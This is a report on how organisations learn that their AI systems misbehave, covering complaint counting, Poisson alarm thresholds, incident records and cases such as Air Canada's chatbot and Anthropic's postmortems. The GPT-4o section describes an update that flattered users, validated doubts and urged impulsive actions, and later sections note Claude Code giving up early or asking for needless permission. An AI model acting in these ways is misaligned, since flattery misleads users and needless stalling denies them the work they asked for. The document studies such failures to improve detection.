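# How organisations find out that their AI systems misbehave: complaints, incident reports, audits and board questions

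## What it means for an AI system to misbehave, and how management hears of it

Companies and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to answer customers, score essays and applications, search records and, increasingly, carry out tasks with software tools. The organisation that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is the deployer. A system can behave in ways its owner doesn't want for weeks before any manager knows, partly because the people who see the effects often can't switch it off. Managers find out through customer complaints, incident reports, audits and questions from the board, and through automated monitoring if someone has set it up. These routes differ a good deal in speed and reliability, and the evidence on them is uneven.

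### Misbehaviour and faults

An AI system misbehaves when, in use, it does not act as its owner intended. The cause may be the model, the prompt (the deployer's written instructions to the model), the data, the surrounding software or misuse by an outsider. A fault is a single underlying cause of misbehaviour, and one fault may affect thousands of cases.

An AI system misbehaves when it acts against its owner's intention, which is narrower than what the software permits. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions over several steps, can stay within its technical authorisation and still violate its owner's expectations. It might publish company material without editorial review, or make an irreversible change where a reversible one would have worked. This definition is useful only if somebody writes the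 intention down, for example as a refund policy, a marking scheme or a list of files that the agent may alter. Owners often work out part of their intention only when an unforeseen case comes up. The five practitioners whom Lee and Kahng interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) described deployments in which colleagues, testers and early users kept finding such cases, and developers typically responded to each one by adding a rule to the prompt. Before the rule existed, two managers could reasonably have disagreed about whether the system had misbehaved.

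Conventional software often produces an error message when it cannot complete an operation, but an AI system that gives a wrong answer has usually completed every operation. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes how Air Canada's customer service chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively. The airline had no such policy, and a Canadian tribunal held it liable. The system registered no failure because no component checked the chatbot's statements against the airline's policies before customers read them.

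Bias can be harder to see, because each decision may look reasonable on its own. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), an engineer working on automated essay scoring said that scoring African American students fairly requires training examples of such students scoring highly, and that the collected data held very few. A model trained on such data may score a strong essay by an African American student too low. That score would still be a valid number on the scale, so only a comparison across many students would reveal the pattern.

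An agent can misbehave by taking an action that its software allows but its owner never meant to allow. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant agent that finished a task and wrote "task complete" notes into a workspace file that the surrounding software reserved for control purposes. Any text in that file caused the model to reply to users with only an acknowledgement code, which the messaging gateway then removed. Users received nothing for 13 hours, even though every component worked as designed.

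Bajaj calls the common property evaluation blindness, meaning that the system fails while every measurement in place returns a normal-looking value. Sometimes no available measurement could expose the failure, and sometimes a suitable one exists but nobody has installed it. The airline's case looks like the second kind, because comparing the answer with the fare policy would have caught the error. Detection depends heavily on whether a program can check the output. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that errors surface quickly in software engineering, where automated checks are possible, whereas legal work needs a qualified practitioner's assessment.

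### A worked example

A hypothetical retailer runs a support assistant that handles 40,000 conversations a month. After an update, the assistant misstates the refund terms in 1% of them. That is 400 conversations a month, or about 13 a day.

The retailer has a single fault, whatever in the update garbled the terms, but it affects 400 cases after one month and 1,200 after three if nobody steps in. The written refund policy makes the retailer's intention clear enough, but the software logs no error. The affected customers receive fluent, polite answers. Some will find out at the returns desk that the answer was wrong, while others will never test it.

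### The path from a fault to a decision

For the retailer's management to act, five things have to happen:

1. The fault occurs.
2. Someone notices an effect of it.
3. Someone records what they noticed.
4. Someone recognises a fault of the system, and not a single mishap.
5. The news reaches a person who can stop or change the system.

Each step after the fault adds delay and loses some of the remaining cases. If half drop out at each of the four steps, one in sixteen reaches management, which for the retailer means 25 of the 400 cases in a month.

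People can miss an AI system's errors even when their task is to check its work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants worked with an agent that operated a computer and then reviewed what it had done. They ended up with a wrong result in one of nine attempts at one task, five of ten at another and ten of twelve at a third, excluding attempts that ran out of time or had technical failures. Many participants looked mainly at the final result and skipped the trace of how the agent had reached it. Knowledge of the subject also matters. *Comparative Analysis of Agent Evaluation Frameworks* (2026) reports nine failures that a human reviewer first passed as correct and reclassified after an automated check flagged them. Five were database queries with valid syntax and a wrong filter. In the other four, the agent had misinterpreted a calculation, and the reviewer,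 who did not know the metric well, accepted the agent's interpretation. A customer who asks an AI system about refunds has less reason to doubt the answer than these reviewers had.

People may not record what they notice, or may record it in a form that helps nobody. A shop assistant who honours the wrong refund terms out of goodwill and closes the matter leaves no record of the AI system's part in it. Automatic records also have gaps. According to *Auditable Agents* (2026), those of deployed agents often lack error paths, retries, approvals and handoffs between agents. In Wu's system, a daily digest failed on two consecutive evenings and the alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The cause was an exhausted usage quota at a backup model supplier, but that detail was lost as the message passed through three programs.

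AI faults differ from ordinary software bugs most in how they are recognised. A single bug report can be enough for an engineer to find and fix faulty code, especially if it includes a stack trace, which lists where in the program the failure happened. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, explain that AI errors leave no such trace and that many of them are random one-offs, so developers need numerous reports of the same problem before they can establish that a failure is systematic. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) bases a reporting scheme on the same premise. Numerous reports can also help win support within the organisation. A manager of a translation product told Holstein and colleagues that a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to convince enough colleagues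 that it needed solving.

Staff recognise a fault only after enough cases accumulate, so losses at the earlier steps delay recognition. Suppose that the retailer's staff begin to suspect the assistant after ten records. If half the affected customers notice the error and half of those leave a record, ten records take about three days to arrive. If one in ten notices and one in ten of those leaves a record, ten records take two and a half months. The shares are arbitrary, but the same fault, occurring at the same rate, stays hidden 25 times as long in the second case.

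The last step is escalation, which means passing a signal to someone with the authority to stop or change the system. One obstacle is volume. Automated monitors at the AI developer Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). AI agents often make a first pass, and many flags may be harmless, but human reviewers depend on the agents to choose well. Another obstacle is that signals can go to the wrong team. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that 14.3% of the incidents people reported at Microsoft moved from one team to another, compared with about 9% of those raised by monitors.

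### Channels, and three measures for them

A channel is a route by which news of misbehaviour reaches people who can act on it. Customer complaints are one channel. They come from the people affected and describe an effect, but seldom its cause. They depend on a customer noticing the harm and thinking it worth complaining about.

An incident report is a record by staff, a supplier or an outsider that a system did harm or nearly did. The writer often knows more about the system than customers do, and can report near misses that never affected them.

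Internal auditors work independently of management, test controls, and report to the board or its audit committee. They can examine areas nobody has complained about, but only at the times and places they choose.

Board questions can reveal misbehaviour indirectly, by making someone check for it. For example, a director may ask how management knows that the assistant quotes the right refund terms, without having found a fault.

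Monitoring is the automated, continuous measurement of a system's inputs, outputs or effects. It catches only what someone decided to measure. Chen and colleagues reproduce a monitor that raises an incident when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. This rule would miss the retailer's fault because a misstated refund term is not a failed call. Even if the monitor counted every misstatement, the 1% rate would be below the threshold. Monitors can also break unnoticed. Wu found 67 automated checks that had run empty commands for months and reported a pass every time. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a violation that the relevant check failed to catch.

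Channels can be compared on three measures. One is detection lag, the time from the start of a fault to the moment someone with authority to act knows of it. In the retailer's case, the lag begins at the update, not at the first complaint, and about 13 more customers get a wrong answer each day it lasts.

Coverage is the share of real faults, rather than affected cases, that a channel reveals. If one of the retailer's 400 affected customers complains and this leads someone to the cause, the channel has found the fault. Finding the other 399 customers then takes a look-back, a search of past cases for everyone the fault affected. Coverage is hard to measure because nobody can count undiscovered faults. Planting known faults, as Wu did, makes it measurable only for the kinds of fault that someone has already imagined.

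Precision is the share of a channel's signals that turn out to be real faults. In the Microsoft data, 11.0% of the generative AI incidents raised by monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those reported by people, so precision was 89% for monitors and about 93% for people. These incidents were tickets in an engineering system, and unsorted customer complaints presumably contain far more noise. There is also a trade-off between precision and the other two measures, because a lower alarm threshold finds more faults sooner but gives engineers more false alarms to investigate.

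### How teams learn of problems in practice

Before chatbots built on large language models were in wide use, Holstein and colleagues studied teams that build machine-learning systems (systems that learn patterns from data). They interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at ten major companies and surveyed 267 more. Interviewees often said that their teams discovered serious fairness problems only through customer complaints or, worse, bad press. One software engineer said, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". In the survey, 51% said it was at least "very" accurate that their teams often discovered serious issues only after deployment, despite user studies beforehand. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that their teams had missed some.

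This is good evidence of a pattern, but not a reliable guide to how common it is. The researchers sought out teams whose products had already attracted critical coverage and recruited others through chains of contacts. They asked only about fairness and did not count how many problems came through each channel.

Recent surveys show that many teams automate their monitoring, but not how they first learn of faults. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) and found that 77% monitor their systems in production: 47% of all respondents mainly by automated means, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% by a mixture. The question was about the technique a team uses, and a team with automated monitoring may still hear of a fault from a customer first. About 40% said that identifying and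 resolving a problem takes from three days to more than a week, but that time includes the repair and may not be counted from when the fault began. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) finds that people play a larger part in checking agents, with 74% of respondents relying on human verification and 52% on a second model as judge. These figures also describe how teams evaluate outputs and do not show who first noticed a failure.

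The Microsoft study comes closer, because it used incident records. Between June 2020 and February 2024, people reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% in other cloud services. Some of the gap reflects the immaturity of the AI services, nearly half of which were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Yet for misbehaviour alone, the share reported by people may well be higher than 38.3%. Of the severe incidents that the study examined in depth, about half were slow or failing services and over a third were failed deployments, which monitors handle well. Only 14.5% were classed as invalid inference, where the service returns a wrong or inappropriate result without any error, and users often identified and reported those.

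Bajaj collected 36 AI failures from court papers, regulatory filings, company post-mortems and the press. In 19 of them no alert fired, and an audit, a manual review or a user complaint revealed the problem. Such sources mostly cover severe cases. Bajaj also assigned the labels, and an independent check of 20 cases covered the class of failure but not how it was discovered. The count of cases without an alert is still more usable than the detection times, which are inconsistent. Bajaj classes more than half of the 36 failures as silent, defined as surfacing weeks to months later, yet gives a median detection time of 72 hours for the whole set.

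Wu's 22 incidents come from a single agent system over eight weeks. A person reading the system's ordinary output caught roughly 70% of the silent failures, which had lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, while 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks mostly passed. Wu included an incident only if the automated indicators had missed it at first, which explains why the tests caught almost none. The system's only human operator was also its owner. If the owner was the person reading the output, as seems likely, then someone with authority knew of a fault as soon as that person noticed it, which is rarely so in a large organisation.

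There seems to be no representative count of how AI faults come to light, though fraud investigators have published one for their own field for years. The public collections of AI incidents cannot provide one. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has fields for the date, the alleged developer and deployer, and the harmed parties, but the main fields that *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) lists include none for how the problem was discovered. Such a field would settle little anyway, because seven submitters (counting all anonymous contributors as one) supplied more than 70% of the incidents, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) reports. An organisation that wants to know how its own faults come to light therefore has to keep its own count. Wu advises recording in every incident report how long the failure had gone unnoticed and who finally noticed it.

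## Turning customer complaints into a measurable signal

The retailer's support assistant attracts complaints even when it works as intended. Some customers dislike the refund policy, others wanted to speak to a person, and a few misread a correct answer. To learn anything from complaints, the retailer has to know whether more of them arrive than in a normal month. That takes five steps:

1. Collect complaints from every place where they arrive.
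2. Tag each one by system, version and topic.
3. Establish a baseline, meaning the number to expect when nothing is wrong.
4. Set an alarm threshold, meaning the count at which someone must investigate.
5. Read a sample of the conversations behind each alarm.

### Collecting and tagging complaints

The retailer's customers may press a thumbs-down button, write an email, phone the call centre, argue at the returns desk, post on social media or dispute a charge with their bank. If a fault produces four extra complaints a month, they could go to four different departments, none of which would have reason to suspect a pattern. One team therefore needs to receive every complaint. Those from the returns desk deserve particular attention, because many customers will first learn there that the assistant misinformed them.

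A feedback button alone isn't enough. In a survey of 526 ChatGPT users reported in *Constraining Participation* (2024), 34.6% of those who explained why they had not submitted feedback through the interface had not known that they could, and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. The European Union's AI Act provides for systematic collection of data on high-risk systems throughout their lifetime, and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) suggests that user feedback could provide such data for lower-risk systems too.

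The version tag should cover the model, the prompt, the settings and the surrounding software, because any of them may cause the fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless example. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff counted its verbal tics and found that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but they did not yet know why. Some months later they split the mentions by personality setting. The "Nerdy" setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, which led them to a training reward that favoured metaphors about creatures.

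More technical detail also helps. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rebuilt its feedback command while investigating falling quality. Users could then mark a result as a bug, good, bad or other, and engineers could trace a report to the exact conversation and the hardware that had served it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. A retailer that buys its model from a provider won't know which hardware handled a customer's conversation, but it can record the time and a conversation identifier so that the provider can look this up.

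### How many complaints a fault produces

The expected number of extra complaints is a product of four terms:

extra complaints = affected cases × share of customers who notice × share of those who complain × share of complaints that staff tag correctly

Suppose that 20% of the retailer's 400 affected customers notice the error, 10% of those complain, and staff file half of the complaints under the right topic. These assumed shares give 400 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4 extra complaints a month under that topic. Because the shares are multiplied, a very low value for any one of them is enough to hide the fault. Where people cannot know that a system harmed them, the share who notice is close to zero.

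The formula also leaves out the delay between an error and the complaint about it. A customer who hears the wrong refund terms today may return the goods in three weeks and complain a week after that, so fewer than four complaints will arrive in the first month after the update.

### Baselines and alarm thresholds

If complaints arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. Suppose the assistant normally draws 25 complaints a month. The standard deviation is then 5, and a common rule sets the alarm at the mean plus three standard deviations, which is 40. The refund fault raises the expected count from 25 to 29. The count then has only about a 3% chance of reaching 40 in any one month, so the retailer would wait 33 months on average for an alarm.

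The same four complaints stand out if staff count each topic separately. Suppose one complaint a month normally concerns the refund terms, and the fault raises the expected number to five. If five or more complaints in a month trigger an alarm, the monthly chance of detecting the fault is about 56% and the mean wait is about 1.8 months. In that time, the assistant misinforms roughly 700 customers.

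| What the retailer counts | Baseline | Expected with the fault | Alarm at | Chance of an alarm each month | Mean wait | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints about the assistant | 25 | 29 | 40 | 3% | 33 months | 0.003 |
| Complaints about refund terms | 1 | 5 | 4 | 73% | 1.4 months | 0.95 over 50 such topics |
| Complaints about refund terms | 1 | 5 | 5 | 56% | 1.8 months | 0.18 over 50 such topics |

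The three-standard-deviation rule would set the refund alarm at four. But the Poisson distribution is lopsided at such small means, and about one normal month in 53 reaches four. A retailer that tracks 50 topics of this size would have nearly one false alarm a month. Raising the threshold to five cuts that to about 0.18 a month, or one every five and a half months, and delays a real alarm by less than half a month.

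Whether 0.18 false alarms a month is tolerable depends on how common real faults are. If a fault of this size appears somewhere in the 50 topics every six months, there are about 0.17 true alarms a month, and precision is roughly one half. That is poor compared with the Microsoft incident tickets, but checking a false alarm here only means reading a few dozen conversations.

More accurate tagging also raises the baseline, which limits how much it improves detection. If staff filed 90% of complaints correctly instead of half, the refund baseline would rise from 1 to 1.8 and the extra complaints from 4 to 7.2. With the alarm set at seven complaints to keep false alarms rare, the monthly chance of detection would be 79%.

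Counting weekly makes little difference for a fault this small. With an alarm at three complaints a week, the mean wait is 7.6 weeks, about the same as before, and false alarms across the 50 topics rise to about 0.5 a month. Weekly counts help with large faults. If the assistant misstated the terms in 10% of conversations, the refund topic would receive about ten extra complaints a week, and the retailer would almost certainly know after one week instead of four.

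Real complaint counts vary more than a Poisson model predicts. The baseline should be a rate per thousand conversations, since a December with 60,000 conversations would bring 37 or 38 complaints even without a fault. Complaints also come in clusters, for example after a delivery strike, so the retailer should compare the variance of its past monthly counts with their mean. If the variance is twice the mean, the standard deviation for a baseline of 25 is about 7 and the alarm threshold should be 46. The baseline will also be too high if the months used to set it included a fault. If the assistant had misstated the refund terms since launch, the resulting complaints would be counted as normal and would never raise an alarm.

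### What is known about complaint rates

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) provides some field data on the 1% error rate. Domain experts compared a live customer-support agent with a control, over 747 interactions in total, and found at least one error in 9.3% of the agent's interactions and 25.9% of the control's. The rate of critical errors was 0.7% in 722 interactions (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 1.6%), so 1% is a realistic rate for a serious misstatement. The agent's operators recorded no operational incidents during about five weeks of monitoring after deployment, so errors at this rate can evidently occur without being recorded as incidents.

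The shares of misinformed customers who notice and complain are much harder to estimate, and nobody seems to have published them for AI systems. The nearest measurement is of ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed about 6,300 conversations between 372 developers at Google and an internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in 2% of conversations and on 0.6% of turns. The worked example also has 2% of affected customers complaining (0.2 × 0.1), but the match does little to support that number, because the Google figure includes positive ratings and conversations without any error, and developers often find out within minutes that code doesn't work. At most, the Google figure is a reason not to assume that a large share of users will speak up.

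Users express far more dissatisfaction in what they type. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of the developers' messages, and it rated about 7% of turns as negative. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of dissatisfaction in 9.1% of multi-turn conversations (13,582 of 148,715) from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Such figures depend heavily on what counts as feedback. *WildFeedback* found feedback, positive or negative, in 12.8% of conversations, whereas *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found it in 48.5% of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in the same collection. An organisation can therefore compare its rate only with its own earlier rate, measured in the same way.

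More signals may not make the retailer's fault easier to find. If 9.1% of its 40,000 conversations contained some dissatisfaction, the baseline would be about 3,650 and the standard deviation about 60. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off only after 181 more dissatisfied conversations, or 45% of the 400 that the fault affects. But few of the affected customers will object during the chat, because the answer still looks right to them. Automated analysis of tone is better suited to faults that annoy people immediately, such as an assistant repeating itself, while the few complaints from the returns desk are more useful for detecting believable wrong answers.

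### How complaints reached Anthropic before its tests found the faults

Anthropic has twice published an account of faults in its Claude models or products that users noticed before the company's own checks detected them. Most of the dates in the table are repair dates, so the detection lag was somewhat shorter than the number of days shown.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
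| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Corrupted output, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler bug in the selection of words | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September 2025 (Opus 3) | 9 and 17 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
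| Prompt instruction limiting length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) covers the faults of August 2025. The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4, close to the retailer's 1%. Users began to report worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not easily distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which distributes requests among servers, misrouted many more requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, 20 times the initial share.

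The low initial rate was only one reason the reports looked like noise. Users whose requests went to the wrong server tended to stay on it, so some had persistent trouble while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other. From 25 August the faults overlapped, producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect the reports with its recent changes. When complaints spiked on 29 August, staff did not immediately link them to a load-balancing change that seemed routine. An organisation is more likely to make that link if it plots its complaint count against a log of every change, including those that nobody expects to affect the answers.

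Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, which a benchmark that scores the final result can then miss. Complaints remained useful after the first repairs. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, listed two bugs as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, the company added that one of them had also affected another model, Opus 3. It had noticed user reports that matched the bug.

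The spring 2026 faults were in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and related products. According to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March and again found them hard to tell from normal variation. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

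Internal testing failed for a different reason in each case. Before lowering the default reasoning effort, Anthropic had tested the change and accepted slightly lower quality in exchange for faster answers. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, so finding and confirming the cause took over a week. The instruction to write less caused no decline in several weeks of the original evaluations. When staff later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Many employees were also using a different build of the product from the one customers had.

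Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort deliberately, so the result was arguably not misbehaviour. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff. Complaints can therefore reveal mistaken decisions as well as systems that don't do what their owners intended, and a complaints team should have somewhere to send both kinds.

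Some users kept more detailed records than a complaint form would have asked for. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 of her company's Claude Code sessions. According to TechRadar, she counted how often Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission, and the total rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. InfoQ cautions that Anthropic's account does not verify all her claims, although the symptoms closely match the three causes. A complaint that includes a baseline deserves an engineer's immediate attention, however many complaints arrive that month. Delay also damages trust. Fortune (2026) reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

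### Reading the conversations behind an alarm

An alarm shows only that the count is unusual. Someone then has to read conversations, starting with those of the customers who complained. If the alarm on refund terms went off at five complaints, about four of them probably come from the fault, and someone comparing the conversations with the refund policy could confirm the error within an hour.

The organisation next needs to find out whether the error also affected people who didn't complain. Suppose 2,000 of the month's 40,000 conversations concern refunds. The 400 wrong answers are then one in five of these, and a random sample of 14 refund conversations has a 96% chance of containing at least one. Tagging all conversations by topic, not just the complaints, makes this sample easy to draw.

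Privacy rules can keep staff from reading the conversations they need to investigate complaints. In August 2025, Anthropic's internal controls limited how and when engineers could access conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback. This protected users, but it kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to identify or reproduce bugs. The company plans to build tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. A retailer can ease the problem by letting customers attach their conversation to a complaint. If it also reviews a random sample of conversations, it needs to decide, before any problem is suspected, who may read those that nobody reported and which personal details to remove first.

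Reading the reported conversations also helps when users notice a real problem but mistake its cause. Some Codex users said that tasks took much longer than before. Tibo and the team monitored response times closely and found that they had improved. In a few of the reported conversations, however, the model was retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. Those users had waited longer, but measuring individual responses would not have shown the delay.

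### Approval that hides a fault

A fault can go unnoticed because users like it. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. In an A/B test, ratings and usage figures from a small group of users given the new version suggested that people liked it. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI weighed this against the positive figures and released the update.

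Once the update was in general use, OpenAI staff spent two days monitoring usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear to them that the behaviour was unacceptable. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day. User feedback had misled OpenAI before the release but helped it correct the problem afterwards. One plausible reason is that a test built on ratings and usage measures whether people enjoy the answers, while public complaints come from people who have read other users' conversations as well as their own.

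The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, and OpenAI thinks this probably amplified the shift, because users can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then used similar ratings to help decide whether to release the result. Any organisation that uses customer satisfaction both to tune a system and to monitor it runs the same risk.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides further evidence that users can approve of harmful conversations. Users rated conversations with Claude more favourably than average when the conversations had a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions. Ratings were still above average where users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs, but well below average where the conversation had distorted their value judgements or actions, perhaps because those users had come to regret the outcome.

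If the retailer's assistant tells customers they have 60 days to return goods when the policy allows 30, they will be pleased with the answer, and the satisfaction score may rise in the month of the update. An unexplained rise in approval after a change therefore calls for the same sampling as a rise in complaints. The record should also include testers' doubts and the name of whoever overruled them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over such qualitative signals, even when the A/B results look good.

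### One complaint treated as one dispute

The earlier example of Air Canada's chatbot giving wrong advice on bereavement fares shows what happens when staff settle a complaint without asking about the system. According to the small-claims decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024), Jake Moffatt consulted the chatbot on 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, and applied for the reduced fare on 17 November. He exchanged emails with the airline over the following months, and on 5 February 2023 he sent a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot.

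The airline thus had a written acknowledgement of the error 89 days after the conversation and 83 days after Moffatt's application. He had applied under a procedure that did not exist, and the airline might have discovered the chatbot's error sooner if it had asked him where he had read about it. It is unclear whether his earlier emails mentioned the chatbot. The tribunal was deciding only one passenger's claim, so it did not establish when the chatbot began to give this answer, when the airline corrected it, how many other passengers received it or whether anyone with authority over the chatbot read the representative's note.

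The airline continued to treat the matter as a dispute with Moffatt. It said it had offered him a $200 coupon, and it argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The sum was trivial for an airline, but the same answer may have misled other customers who gave up after the first refusal.

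One complaint is below any sensible threshold, so counting complaints would not have caught this error. A retailer therefore needs a rule that any complaint containing the assistant's own words goes to the system's owner the same day if those words contradict a written policy, even if it is the only one. One screenshot cannot show how often the error occurs, but it gives an engineer an exact phrase to search for. The customer service agent can settle the refund in the meantime, and the case stays open until someone has checked whether other customers got the same answer.

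### Duplicate, coordinated and mistaken complaints

If the alarm threshold is five complaints, two angry customers who each write by chat, by email and on social media produce six and trigger an alarm even when the system has no fault. The retailer should therefore count distinct customers or, better, distinct conversations.

Coordinated complaints are harder to handle. A popular post about the assistant may prompt people with the same problem to come forward, but it may also lead people who haven't used the assistant to repeat the accusation. Staff can tell the two groups apart by a conversation identifier or a purchase date, but not by wording alone, because honest customers also copy phrases from posts. Complaints that arrived before the post are particularly valuable because it cannot have influenced them. Staff should not automatically discard the remaining complaints, since a burst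 of copies can follow a genuine discovery, and a single verified conversation among them is enough reason to investigate further.

Mistaken complaints come in steadily and are mostly part of the baseline. A customer may accuse the assistant of lying when it has correctly explained a policy he dislikes. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) considers badly written prompts and refusals to answer as alternative explanations for negative feedback. The public may also be only partly right that a system has become worse. Reports about Codex increased around the launch of a new model in September 2025. Tibo and colleagues found no single large fault that would explain a steady decline, but they did find several small ones, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

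Grouping similar reports helps with all three problems. It brings together duplicates and complaints that describe one fault in different words, such as "the shop refused my return" and "your chat said 60 days". Cabrera and colleagues tested an early version of the method on a program that detected whether people in photographs wore glasses. They collected 163 short explanations of its errors from paid online workers. Their software extracted key phrases and mapped them by similarity of meaning, so that "frames" and "rims" appeared close together. Ten practitioners then used the map to look for patterns, and seven suspected that the program had trouble with thin, clear or rimless glasses. When the researchers retrained the program with extra images of the kinds the practitioners had identified, it improved more than with a similar number of ordinary images.

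The experiment was small, and eight of the ten practitioners were doctoral students. The workers saw only images that the program was known to have misclassified, so the experiment did not test whether users notice errors in the first place. A language model could now do the sorting, but better sorting would not remove two weaknesses that Cabrera and colleagues identified in grouped reports. The reports contain only failures, so the system may handle most similar cases correctly, and people's explanations of a failure may be wrong.

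Both weaknesses are reasons to test the assistant on new cases. If several customers complain that it gets refunds wrong for sale items, the retailer can write fifty versions of the refund question, half about sale items and half about full-price goods, and put them all to both the current version of the assistant and the one before the update. If only the current version makes errors, and it makes them for both kinds of goods, the customers have found a real fault, but it is broader than they reported. A search limited to sale items would then miss many of the people affected.

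## When the people harmed do not complain

An alarm on complaints can go off only if some of the people harmed complain, and sometimes hardly any do. A computer system in Michigan produced tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings, but people appealed only about 7% of all its findings. New York City's enforcement agency received two complaints in two years about automated hiring tools. From a low count alone, an organisation can't tell whether little is wrong or one of the shares in the complaint-count formula is close to zero.

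### Reasons for silence

People often don't know that an AI system helped make a decision about them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California lawsuit against a supplier of hiring software, the plaintiff alleges that he submitted over 150 applications through Workday's website without hearing back. According to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*, he realised that software was handling his applications only when a bot replied. In July 2024 the court let his claims against Workday proceed, without deciding whether they were true. Someone who had sent only three applications would have had even less reason to suspect that software was involved.

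People who see only their own result also have nothing to compare it with. A rejected applicant doesn't see the other applications, so she can't tell whether a man with the same record got an interview.

Complaining can be risky too. An applicant may hope to apply to the same employer next year, and someone on unemployment benefit depends on the agency they would be accusing. A complaint log does not record people who kept quiet for such reasons, so it is very hard to say how many there are.

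Others try to complain but fail because the complaint process does not work. Some people like the faulty output, as many users liked GPT-4o's flattery.

These reasons apply to some systems far more than others, so complaint counts for different systems aren't comparable. A shop's AI assistant that gets 25 complaints a month may well do less harm than a hiring tool that gets none.

### Two complaints in two years in New York City

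New York City's Local Law 144 covers software whose score, classification or recommendation replaces or substantially assists a hiring or promotion decision. Employers who use such a tool must have it tested for bias every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, mostly by responding to complaints.

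In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about automated hiring tools in those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026).

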